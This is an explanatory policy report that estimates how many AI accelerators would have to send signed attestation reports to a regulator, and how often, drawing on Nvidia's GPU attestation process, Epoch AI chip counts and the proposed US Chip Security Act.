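# Estimating the verification load of attesting every frontier AI accelerator

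## What a chip report contains and how the load is calculated

Developers train and run advanced AI systems on specialized processors called accelerators, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. A government that wants to know who can build such systems has reason to track the chips, and under some proposals, each chip would send a regulator a digitally signed report on its identity and condition. Whether one regulator could check the reports from every advanced AI chip depends on how many chips there are, how often each one reports, how large a report is and how much work it takes to check one.

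Some of the tools for attesting chips already exist. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on November 30 that Nvidia will require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. A customer can use the tool to prove the identity and location of its chips. The records are used in audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, and the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Congress may go further with a bill, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), that would require exported chips to have a security mechanism that can reveal illegal diversion. A House committee passed the bill in March 2026, and lawmakers were negotiating it in November as part of the annual defense bill. The Commerce Department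 would choose the mechanism, and both location checks over a network and periodic on-site audits would qualify.

Neither measure gives a central regulator a signed report from every chip on a fixed schedule, but stricter schemes would need something close to that. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys designs in which an authority periodically renews a cryptographic license on the chip, and the chip slows down or stops when the license lapses.

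### Remote attestation and its roles

Remote attestation lets a device prove its identity and software state to a distant party with a signed report. The device uses public-key cryptography to sign the report with a private key that never leaves it. Anyone who has the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the report since it was signed. A certificate, itself a signed statement, links the device's public key to the manufacturer.

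Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, set out a common vocabulary for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards. Their roles map onto a regulated chip fleet like this:

| Role | Task | Who fills it for a regulated fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | The chip, in a company's data center |
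| Verifier | Checks the evidence against a policy | A service run by or for the regulator |
| Verifier owner | Sets that policy | The regulator |
| Endorser | Vouches for the device's keys | The manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the approved measurements | The manufacturer |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The regulator's licensing or enforcement staff |

The manufacturer appears twice in the table, so a regulator that runs its own verifier still relies on Nvidia to say which chips are genuine and which firmware is acceptable. The table has no row for the chip's owner, although the owner's staff control the server, the network connection and the building.

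In commercial attestation, a bank that rents a GPU wants assurance that the cloud company cannot read its data, and the bank can run the verifier in its own virtual machine. For a regulator, the company using the GPU, such as an AI developer, may be the party under inspection, so Ansari describes the developer as the attester and the regulator as the verifier. The check then has to run outside the developer's machine. This creates the load problem, because work that thousands of customers can each do for their own GPUs has to be done in one place.

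### One exchange with an Nvidia GPU

Nvidia has only partly documented how its GPUs attest. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the process for the H100, a data-center GPU, partly by intercepting calls in Nvidia's software. *EnclaveX* (2026), which presents a system for running AI workloads on protected hardware, gives a matching account. If a regulator's service were the verifier, one exchange would go roughly as follows.

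The verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number that the GPU must include in its report. Without the nonce, an owner could record one good report and send it again every hour.

The GPU responds with signed measurements. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each GPU's silicon. When the GPU starts, it combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key, which it signs with the identity key. The GPU then uses the attestation key to sign the report. Gu and colleagues found 64 records in a report, each with a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. Another block of data identifies the driver and firmware versions.

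Next, the verifier must establish whose key signed the report. Five certificates form a chain from the attestation key, through the device's identity and two intermediate certificates, up to Nvidia's root. The verifier discards the root certificate it receives and uses a copy it already holds, because a compromised driver could otherwise supply a complete forged chain. Nvidia can revoke certificates after issuing them, so the verifier also checks the status of each one through Nvidia's Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) service.

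These checks show only that a real GPU produced the measurements. To judge the measurements themselves, the verifier reads the driver and firmware versions from the report and downloads two signed files containing the matching reference values from Nvidia. It checks the signatures and certificate chains on those files too, then compares each measurement with the reference values and fails the GPU if any of them doesn't match.

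Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the short findings that make up the verdict: whether the nonce matches, whether the report's signature verifies, the status of each certificate chain, whether the measurements agree with the reference values, whether debugging is off, and an overall result of true or false. In commercial use the result takes effect immediately, because the GPU releases the keys for its protected session only after the attestation chain validates, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

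A regulator's verdict would have no such automatic effect unless somebody built a mechanism for it. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, treats such an effect as essential because a verifier needs something to grant or withhold, and results that go into an unread log do nothing for security. Enforcement also makes mistakes more serious, since one faulty signal can lead to the rejection of hardware worth millions. At a hundred million checks a day, even a very rare software bug would produce false failures daily.

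A regulator could delegate some of the checking. Nvidia already runs a cloud verifier, the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service, which examines a GPU's evidence and issues a signed token with the result. Birkholz and colleagues call this the passport model, because the device obtains a document from one authority and shows it to another. A regulator that accepted Nvidia's tokens would have little to check beyond each token's signature, but Nvidia would then be judging its own products on the regulator's behalf. Running a separate verifier removes only part of that dependence. Intel offers a third-party service that normally forwards GPU evidence to Nvidia (Intel, 2026). The service's optional local verifier checks the evidence itself but still gets the reference values and revocation status from Nvidia.

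### The load model

A regulator's computing load is better measured in signature checks than in elapsed time. *EnclaveX* reports 100 attestations of a server with one H200 GPU, covering both the server's processor and the GPU, with a mean time of 1.16 seconds from start to result. That figure includes the time the server spent collecting evidence, which is work for the company's hardware rather than the regulator's. The test also ran the verifier on the same host and skipped some checks that the software could not yet perform on that hardware.

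The number of checks per report depends on which results the verifier has stored. Each report has a new signature to check. Without stored results, the verifier must also check the four links in the device's five-certificate chain, for a total of five checks before any revocation responses or reference files. GPUs with the same driver and firmware share reference files, and many chips share the upper certificates, so a verifier can check these once and store the results. If it has also checked a GPU's own certificates since the GPU last restarted, only the report's signature may remain to be checked. Revocation responses are harder to reuse for long, because a certificate may have been revoked since the response was issued.

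Four formulas turn these quantities into a load:

- **Report rate** (reports per second) = chips × devices reporting per chip ÷ reporting interval in seconds
- **Computing** (processor cores) = report rate × signature checks per report ÷ checks per core per second
- **Bandwidth** (bytes per second) = report rate × bytes per report
- **Storage** (bytes) = bandwidth × retention time in seconds

A site with 100,000 chips has slightly fewer than Fleet Intelligence already covers. If each chip reports hourly and nothing else at the site reports, the site sends 100,000 × 1 ÷ 3,600, or about 28 reports a second, which is 2.4 million a day. At five signature checks per report, the verifier performs 139 checks a second. At 10 kB per report, a round planning assumption, it receives 278 kB a second, and keeping every report for a year takes just under 9 TB.

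The load is proportional to the number of chips and to how often they report. Forty million chips on the same schedule, a convenient reference case, would send 400 times as many reports: 11,111 a second, or 960 million a day. Moving from hourly to daily reports divides the load by 24, and moving to a report every minute multiplies it by 60. These rates are averages, and the actual load matches them only if reports arrive evenly. If every chip at the 100,000-chip site reported within the same minute, the verifier would receive 1,667 reports a second for that minute and none for the rest of the hour.

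The term "devices reporting per chip" is easy to overlook. Confidential computing, the protected mode for which Nvidia built GPU attestation, pairs each GPU report with one from the server's processor. Other parts can report as well. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers network adapters, BlueField data-processing units and a switch chip that connects GPUs. Suppose the site's servers hold eight GPUs each and each server adds one processor report. There are then nine reports for every eight chips, and the rate rises from 28 to 31 a second. If the rules also require reports from eight network adapters per server, the rate reaches 59 a second, about double the rate for the accelerators alone.

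### What the model leaves out

The formulas count reports but don't account for whether the reports can be trusted. Everything above assumes that only the GPU can use its key. Gu and colleagues describe a fairly demanding threat model, in which the attacker may control the server, rewrite the GPU's firmware or pull the GPU out of its slot. The model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the connections inside, which they regard as difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

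That exclusion is more acceptable to a cloud customer than to a regulator. A company under inspection keeps the chips in its own building for years, and if it owns thousands, it can accept ruining some. One extracted identity key could be worth the loss, since its holder could sign valid reports for a chip that has been moved elsewhere. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession makes a number of attacks possible in general, which is why a verifier might trust devices on its own premises but not those that others own. Ansari judges that there is a substantial, though narrowing, gap between commercial attestation and a version that could withstand a nation state with physical access. Adding verifier capacity does not narrow that gap.

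A full set of valid reports from the 100,000-chip site would establish that genuine GPUs were running approved firmware, but not whether they were training a frontier model or serving a chatbot. The measurements also do not cover all of Nvidia's own software. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer describes loading a modified kernel driver, the program through which the operating system controls the GPU, and finding that verification still passed. The reply explains that the GPU measures the firmware the driver loads onto it and does not check the driver directly. The developer concluded that a check on the driver would have to come from the processor's attestation.

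Software can extend the measurements to the application. *EnclaveX* does this with a kernel module that added about 15 milliseconds to each attestation in a test with a trivial program. The obstacle is that the verifier needs an approved value to compare each hash with, and AI developers change their training code constantly and have commercial reasons to keep it private. Ansari cites an assessment by Heim and colleagues that detailed workload verification is not yet possible without seeing the customer's code or data directly.

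The report also omits the chip's location, the fact that export enforcement most needs. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that Nvidia's attestation mechanism carries no information about where a machine physically is. A regulator would have to measure that separately. One method in Ansari's survey times a cryptographic reply from the chip to servers at known places. Because a signal cannot travel faster than light, the reply time puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from each server.

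## How many accelerators would have to report

The five largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) had shipped roughly 20 million of them by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units. Chip companies rarely disclose how many they sell, so Epoch calculates most of the count by estimating what customers spent on chips and dividing that by the price of a chip.

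### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains the steps for each designer. For Nvidia, Epoch starts with the data-center computing revenue in the company's quarterly accounts, splits it among GPU models using remarks from earnings calls, and divides each part by an estimated average price. The result is sensitive to that price. Epoch attributes about $126 billion of revenue to the H100 and the H200, a version with more memory, which works out to 4.2 million GPUs at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000.

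Epoch's model can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and the equivalent of 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwells because Nvidia counted the two pieces of silicon in each package as separate GPUs, so taking such a figure at face value would double the number of devices.

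Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which handles their physical design and orders their manufacture. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 fiscal year. Around 65% of that came from custom accelerators, and Google accounted for perhaps 90% of the custom accelerator revenue, or about $12 billion. Epoch then estimates the price of a chip from the cost of its parts. A TPU v6e costs $1,600 to $1,900 to make, so if Broadcom keeps 60% of the price as gross margin, Google pays between $4,000 and $4,750.

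Indirect estimates can be far off. Epoch first estimated from the size of Amazon's data centers that the company had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. Amazon then disclosed that it had 1.4 million, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the correction in March 2026. For Huawei, Epoch combines other analysts' estimates, which disagree widely. The US Commerce Department put 2025 output at 200,000 chips, while Epoch settled on 800,000.

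Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind these numbers, gives 90% intervals that mostly run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. Each interval covers one chip model in one quarter. Some of the errors should cancel in a total, but a wrong assumption about Nvidia's prices would not, because it would affect every quarter. The total leaves out chips designed by Meta, Microsoft, Intel and several startups. Epoch thinks chips from all the missing makers account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, but their share of devices could be larger, because Meta alone has deployed hundreds of thousands of mostly weak chips.

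The rows of Epoch AI's *ai chip production*, a table from January 2026, add up to 20.7 million chips: 9.5 million for Nvidia, 5.7 million for Google, 3.5 million for Amazon, 1.25 million for Huawei and 0.8 million for AMD. The table predates the Trainium2 correction, which lowers Amazon's count to 2.4 million and the total to 19.6 million. Its data also end in late October for Nvidia, early November for Google and September for AMD, so the full-year figure should be about a million higher.

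### Why H100-equivalents give the wrong count

Most published figures on AI hardware are in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculates these by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. The unit is useful for comparing computing power, but a verifier receives one report per device, regardless of its speed. A B200, the main early Blackwell GPU, counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, a Trainium2 as 0.67, and an H20, which Nvidia weakened for sale in China, as 0.15.

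Chip counts are easy to confuse with H100-equivalents because both totals were about 20 million at the end of 2025. They have since diverged. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimate that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch's January table lists about 780,000 for the same quarter of 2025. The number of TPUs shipped per quarter hardly changed over that year, but their total computing power rose from 0.8 million to 2 million H100-equivalents.

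### Carrying the count to the end of 2026

No complete count for 2026 exists yet, so the figures below are extrapolations of varying quality.

Nvidia accounts for the largest part of the count. TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026) cites an estimate by analysts at the financial firm Fubon that Nvidia would supply 8.2 million data-center GPUs in 2026. TechSpot filed the story as a rumor. Epoch's table doesn't cover the last nine weeks of 2025, which add another 0.8 million, assuming shipments continued at October's rate.

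Google's 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter were about 65% more than in the second, which implies about 485,000 in the second. Applying that lower rate to the preceding eight months gives 1.3 million. The fourth-quarter figure of 1 million is a guess based on Broadcom's forecast that its AI chip revenue would rise to $21.7 billion, reported in Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. The other three designers have published nothing usable for 2026, so this estimate uses their recent rates instead.

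| Designer | Shipped by late 2025 (Epoch, corrected) | Added by end of 2026 (extrapolated) | Total | Basis for the addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 9.5 million | 9.0 million | 18.5 million | Fubon's estimate, plus nine weeks at October's rate |
| Google | 5.7 million | 3.1 million | 8.8 million | Two quarterly figures, extended in both directions |
| Amazon | 2.4 million | 2.0 million | 4.4 million | Growth of 11–22% a quarter, as Epoch modeled for 2025 |
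| Huawei | 1.3 million | 0.8 million | 2.1 million | Same output as in 2025 |
| AMD | 0.8 million | 0.6 million | 1.4 million | Five more quarters at the rate of mid-2025 |
| All five | 19.7 million | 15.5 million | 35.2 million | |

About 14 million of the added chips belong to 2026. Sales of computing power provide a rough check on that number. The chip designers Epoch covers sold over 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and Juniewicz and You (2026) find in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year. Sales in 2026 should then exceed 25 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.8 per chip, which is plausible for a mix of Blackwells, TPUs and weaker chips.

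The total depends heavily on Fubon's figure for Nvidia's 2026 shipments. If Fubon counted pieces of silicon, as Huang did, those shipments would be nearer 4 million and the total about 31 million. A range of 30 to 40 million chips shipped seems fair.

### Chips that have shipped but are not running

Only installed, working chips can report. Epoch counts chips once they are delivered, even if the building for them isn't ready, and doesn't subtract them when they are retired.

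Retirements reduce the total only slightly because the industry was much smaller a few years ago. Epoch puts a chip's typical life at three to six years. With a four-year life, the chips that shipped in 2022 would be retired by the end of 2026. Nvidia earned $11.3 billion from data-center computing in the fiscal year closest to 2022, mostly from the A100, the H100's predecessor. At around $12,000 each, that is about 0.9 million GPUs. With a three-year life, 2023's shipments would also be retired, bringing the total to perhaps 3.5 million. Two million is a reasonable allowance for retirements.

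Chips waiting to be deployed matter more. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows for a lag of several months between Nvidia's sales and the chips' deployment when estimating how many Nvidia chips OpenAI uses. If the lag is three months across the industry, about 4 million chips, most of those shipped in the last quarter of 2026, are not yet running at the end of the year. Subtracting both groups from 35 million leaves about 29 million accelerators able to report.

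### What counts as a frontier chip

A rule covering every data-center accelerator would apply to all 29 million, including H20s and old A100s that nobody would choose for training a leading model. A performance threshold would cut the number, and the H100 is an obvious place to set it.

Epoch's January table lists 4.31 million H100s and H200s through October 2025, 0.12 million H800s (a version of the H100 made for China), 1.60 million B200s and 0.94 million B300s, a later Blackwell. These add up to just under 7 million Nvidia GPUs, in line with Huang's 4 million plus 3 million. Other makers add far fewer. Google had received only about 80,000 TPU v7s, its first chip above the line. AMD adds between 0.4 and 0.8 million, where the lower figure covers only the year to September 2025 and the higher one is its total. The full count is therefore about 7.6 million.

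That result depends on the exact threshold, because several popular chips are just below it. Google had 2.3 million TPU v6e chips, each rated at 0.93 of an H100.

| Minimum performance, in H100s | Chips shipped by late 2025 | Chips shipped by end of 2026 (extrapolated) | Main chips brought in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.6 million | 20 million | H100, H200, B200, B300, TPU v7 |
| 0.9 | 10 million | 23 million | TPU v6e |
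| 0.6 | 12 million | 27 million | Trainium2, Huawei's Ascend 910C |
| None | 20 million | 35 million | A100, H20, older TPUs |

The end-of-2026 figures count nearly all of Nvidia's 2026 sales as Blackwell or better and put all of Amazon's 2026 chips in the 0.6 row. Some of the Amazon chips will be the newer Trainium3, which could move up to 2 million chips into a higher row. A fixed threshold covers a growing share of all chips shipped, rising from under 40% by late 2025 to well over half by late 2026, because almost every new design meets it. A regulator would have to keep raising the threshold to limit the number of chips that must report.

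A per-chip threshold can also exempt large AI sites. Amazon's largest data center, in New Carlisle, Indiana, serves Anthropic, a leading AI developer, and runs on Trainium2 chips. Epoch estimates that it held about 714,000 of them in late December 2025, with another 320,000 at a sister site in Madison, Mississippi. A threshold set at one H100 would exempt both sites. Chipmakers can also design products to stay below a threshold. Nvidia made the A800, H800 and H20 specifically to fit under successive American export limits.

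The alternative is to cover every chip the frontier developers use, regardless of performance. Nobody publishes that total, but parts of it can be estimated. By mid-2026, Epoch AI put the New Carlisle site at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts of power. If the site still used only Trainium2, it would have about 1.05 million chips, which would send about 290 reports a second on an hourly schedule. Epoch estimates OpenAI's chip count from its power capacity. In its example, OpenAI adds 100 megawatts in a year when Nvidia sells equal numbers of H100s, which need 1,500 watts each when installed, and A100s, which need 1,000. If OpenAI's new chips match that mix, it adds 40,000 of each, with 60 megawatts for the H100s and 40 for the A100s.

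Broadcom and two investment firms have arranged to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. A modern chip draws about 1,000 watts, and a data center needs roughly twice the power its chips draw, so 20 gigawatts would run about 10 million chips. The current total for all frontier developers is probably several million chips. It could be much higher if every TPU counts, since Google's AI laboratory shares them with the rest of the company and with cloud customers.

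A rule based on who uses the chips would be harder to administer than one based on hardware. Developers rent much of their computing, so a chip could enter the regulated fleet when a lease begins and leave it when the lease ends. The registry would need to track leases as well as serial numbers. It would also omit a new developer's chips until someone identified the developer.

H100-equivalents are also a misleading guide to how many reports the largest sites would send. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Even Huawei's 910C provides only 0.77 of an H100's computing capacity. If Horinger used that chip throughout and Colossus 2 used only Blackwells, Horinger would have nearly a quarter as many devices sending reports.

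### Placing the 10, 40 and 200 million scenarios

About ten million chips had at least 0.9 times the performance of an H100 in late 2025. Ten million would also be a suitable estimate for a rule limited to frontier developers over the next couple of years. The reference case of 40 million is for a universal rule in the near future. It requires little speculation, because the installed fleet would grow from 29 million chips at the end of 2026 to more than 40 million during 2027 if the industry kept shipping at its 2026 rate.

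Two hundred million is much further away. The number of chips in service eventually settles at annual shipments multiplied by the life of a chip. At 14 million a year and a five-year life, the fleet would level off at about 70 million. Reaching 200 million takes sustained growth in units:

| Growth in units per year after 2026 | Chips with a five-year life, end of 2030 | Fleet passes 200 million |
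|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71 million | Never |
| 20% | 106 million | 2034 |
| 45% | 171 million | 2031 |

The 45% row is based on forecasts from Fubon, which expects Nvidia to reach 12.4 million GPUs in 2028 and Google to deploy 12 to 15 million of its ninth-generation TPUs by then. If the Google figure is one year's output and all other companies ship about 5 million chips, the industry would make about 30 million in 2028. That is slightly more than double the 2026 number, or growth of 45% a year.

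There are good reasons to doubt that the growth would continue into the 2030s. If each chip draws 1,000 watts and the rest of the data center draws another 1,000 watts per chip, 200 million chips would need about 400 gigawatts. Total AI data-center capacity in late 2025 was in the tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Designers are also putting more computing into each chip, as Google's flat unit numbers over the past year show, and a buyer with a fixed supply of electricity doesn't need more chips if each one does more. Two hundred million is therefore more useful as a stress test than as a forecast, at least if only accelerators have to report.

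### Other devices in the rack

A regulator might want reports from host processors and network adapters as well as accelerators, as with the eight-GPU servers described earlier. Many management controllers, the small computers that let staff switch a server on and update its firmware remotely, can attest too.

The most common way to deploy Blackwell GPUs is Nvidia's NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and one host processor for every two GPUs. The other quantities below are assumptions for a typical rack with 18 trays of processors and nine trays of switches, though networking varies by buyer.

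| Device | Number in the rack | Running total per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 72 | 1.0 |
| Host processors, one per two GPUs | 36 | 1.5 |
| Switch chips linking the GPUs, two per switch tray | 18 | 1.75 |
| Network adapters, one per GPU | 72 | 2.75 |
| Data-processing units, two per processor tray | 36 | 3.25 |
| Management controllers, one per tray | 27 | 3.6 |

The rack has 261 devices that might attest. Requiring reports from only the GPUs and host processors would produce half again as many reports as requiring them from the GPUs alone. For the eight-GPU servers, the increase would be an eighth. Requiring all 261 devices to report would produce 3.6 times as many reports as the GPUs alone, unless the rack combines its devices' evidence into one report.

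This choice affects the count as much as several years of growth. If all 40 million accelerators in the reference case sat in such racks, a rule covering every device would require 145 million devices to report. With about 55 million accelerators, the count would reach 200 million, and the fleet could be that large in 2028. A regulator is thus more likely to reach 200 million by defining "device" broadly than through chip sales.

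### Chips the registry might never see

Any count based on lawful owners will omit some accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is roughly a third of China's total AI computing power.

Since this estimate too is in H100-equivalents, the number of devices depends on which chips were smuggled. The median would be 660,000 chips if they were all H100s and about 260,000 if they were all B200s. Either way, that is 1% to 3% of the chips shipped worldwide by then, far less than the uncertainty in the total, so including them would not noticeably change a verifier's load. They matter more for enforcement, because export controls are meant to stop these shipments.

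Chips that China makes for itself would report only to a regulator that China accepted. Huawei accounts for about 2 million of them. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer outside Epoch's five, sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025 and has a target of 500,000 AI chips for 2026. Leaving out both companies would lower the worldwide count by less than a tenth.

Whether the regulator can notice a smuggled chip depends on how it builds its registry. Nvidia gives each GPU its identity key at the factory, so a registry that started from manufacturers' records would include every Nvidia chip that was later smuggled and show it as sold but not reporting. Smuggled chips would be missing from a registry that relied on owners to enroll them.

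## How often each accelerator would report

A regulator using a registry can detect a smuggled chip only when the chip misses a report, so the reporting interval determines how soon that happens. The interval also affects the load more than anything else the regulator decides. Moving from daily reports to one every minute multiplies the report rate by 1,440, while the fleet scenarios of 10 million and 200 million chips differ by a factor of 20.

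### From purpose to interval

A violation that begins just after one report stays unseen until the next. If the interval is T, the regulator learns of the violation after a delay of T at worst and T/2 on average. It then needs some time R to confirm the finding and act. To prevent the harm, it has to finish before H, the time the violation needs to do harm:

T + R < H

Networks fail and servers go down for repairs, so a regulator would probably overlook a few missing reports before investigating. A violator can exploit that tolerance by unplugging the chip. If the regulator overlooks k missed reports in a row, the condition becomes (k + 1)T + R < H. For example, if a violation needs 30 days to do harm, and the regulator takes 10 days to react and overlooks three missed reports, the interval has to be shorter than five days.

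Reaction time often matters more than the reporting interval. If an inspector needs a week to reach a site, cutting the interval from a day to a minute shortens the worst-case delay from eight days to just over seven.

All this assumes that the next report will reveal the violation. It will if the violation leaves a lasting trace, such as a higher reading on a counter that nobody can reset, but not if the owner can undo the violation first. An owner who knows that a chip reports at noon could load unapproved firmware at one o'clock and restore the approved version the next morning. Rehman makes a similar objection to the Chip Security Act's on-site audits, arguing that inspections need to be random or at very short notice because a company that expects the auditors can move incriminating items beforehand.

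A verifier can get the same effect, without adding to the average load, by sending its nonces at unpredictable times. If challenges arrive at random with an average gap of T, the chance that none arrives during a violation of length d is e^(−d/T). With one challenge a day on average, that chance is 72% for an eight-hour violation, 5% for a three-day violation, and less than 0.1% for a week-long violation.

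### Finding diverted chips

The harm from a diverted chip builds up over years of use by the wrong owner, so a regulator that only wants to know which chips have gone missing could ask for one report a month. With monthly reports, a smuggler would gain at most a month of undetected use, about 2% of a chip's four-year working life.

A shorter interval makes sense if the authorities hope to intercept the chips. Removing servers, shipping them abroad and reinstalling them usually takes days, so daily reports would alert the authorities while many of the chips were still in transit. Daily reports would also stop an owner from lending chips to a foreign site between reports. Hourly reports would help further only if customs officers could respond within hours.

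Some diversion would go undetected however often chips reported. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that timing a chip's replies locates it to within about 20 miles at best. A regulator using that method could not reliably tell neighboring data centers apart, and would not detect remote rental by someone in a prohibited country. The estimate does not include a recommendation on how often to check.

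US law doesn't yet set a reporting interval. The March committee version of the Chip Security Act, as Rehman quotes it, allows "periodic" audits or inventories without defining "periodic", and gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Company attestations could also qualify, and location pings would be the toughest option, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could implement the measures, which the chip industry's trade association had called "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

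The bill is now close to passing. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, signaled his support on December 3, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to attach the bill to the annual defense package. Congress still has to pass the package, and its final wording may differ from the March text.

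Nvidia's *Configuration*, a manual page for the Fleet Intelligence agent, lists a default of one attestation every 24 hours and a minimum interval of five minutes. The company operating the machines chooses the interval and can switch attestation off, so a regulator would have to fix the interval by rule and judge compliance by the reports it receives. Nvidia has not fixed an interval for the foreign cloud companies that must adopt the tool, as far as its announcement shows. Voltgrid News found no start date or list of covered chips in the announcement.

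Many existing chips could not follow such a rule through Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which supports attestation only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin GPUs. The service can monitor the millions of Hopper GPUs already in use but not attest them, even though the H100 can sign reports.

### Renewing an operating license

A chip with a time-limited license stops or slows down by itself when the license runs out, so the regulator doesn't have to find it. Each report is a request to renew the license, and the license period limits how long a stolen chip can work. If chips with 30-day licenses requested renewal at the halfway point, they would have 15 days to recover from a failed attempt, and a fleet of 40 million would send 31 requests a second.

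A one-hour license would limit a thief to an hour of use, but it would also stop lawful chips whenever the licensing service failed for an hour. A short license therefore makes sense only if an hour of unauthorized use would do more harm than accidentally shutting down much of the industry.

A license can also limit the amount of computation instead of the time. Ansari describes a design by Petrie that spreads small security blocks across the chip to track a usage allowance, which falls with each authorized computation. A busy chip uses up its allowance sooner than an idle one, so this design has no fixed reporting interval. A chip like the H100 can perform about 10^15 16-bit operations a second. If training achieves 40% of that, an allowance of 10^21 operations would last 29 days of continuous training. A regulator could cap a whole project's computation by limiting the number of allowances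 it issued. Issuing 10,000 would permit 10^25 operations, the amount of training computation above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

Ansari does not say how large the allowance in Petrie's design would be. Ansari also describes the "Global Compute Pause Button," a proposal by Ramiah and colleagues that combines caps on operations with offline licensing, but again gives no renewal period. Neither scheme could start soon. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough.

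### Confirming firmware and configuration

A GPU loads its firmware when it starts, so the measurements in its reports change mainly at restarts. A report sent soon after each restart would show any new firmware version almost at once, while hourly reports between restarts would mostly repeat the same values. If 40 million chips each restarted once a week and reported each time, they would send about 66 reports a second.

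The regulator would still need to know that a restart had happened, since an owner running unapproved firmware is unlikely to report it. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most servers, signs a restart counter along with its measurements. If GPU reports included a similar counter, a daily report would reveal the restart from a firmware swap even after the owner had reversed the swap. The regulator would not learn what the chip had run in between, but it could ask the owner to explain the restart. Without such a counter, the regulator would need random challenges to catch short swaps.

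Routine updates don't justify a shorter interval either. When Nvidia withdraws a firmware version because of a security flaw, large operators need days or weeks to update their machines, so daily reports track their progress well enough. Deliberately altered firmware is more serious because it could falsify other evidence, such as a count of operations. In that case, the right interval depends on how quickly the hidden activity could do harm.

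### Noticing a large cluster or an undeclared training run

Proposals for verifying AI treaties usually concern very large projects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale computing as thousands of AI chips used for multiple months. Its summary sets no reporting interval, but if a violation takes months, weekly reports could be frequent enough.

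Bigger clusters reach the same amount of training sooner. The times below assume 10^15 operations a second at 40% efficiency, as in the license example. According to Ansari, Erben and colleagues have recommended the higher threshold, 10^26 operations, for the EU.

| H100-class chips in the cluster | Time to 10^25 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 days | 7.9 years |
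| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 700,000 | 9.9 hours | 4.1 days |

Weekly reports would be frequent enough for a cluster of 10,000 chips, and daily reports would be enough for one of 100,000 if the regulator could react within about two days. At 700,000 chips, roughly the computing power of Amazon's site in New Carlisle, hourly reports would leave almost nine hours to respond before the run reached the lower threshold. A regulator would presumably already know about a site that large and could ask it to report more often than everyone else.

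Building a new cluster requires weeks of cabling, but a cloud company can link chips on an existing network within minutes by changing software settings. The training run still takes the time shown in the table, so the reporting interval should be based on training time rather than how quickly a company can assemble a cluster.

Today's reports don't show what a chip is working on or which other chips it is working with, so the regulator would need additional evidence. A tamper-resistant count of operations would be the kind least affected by late reports, since a late report would still include everything the chip had done. Ansari points out that today's performance counters aren't tamper-resistant, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and software can access them through firmware interfaces.

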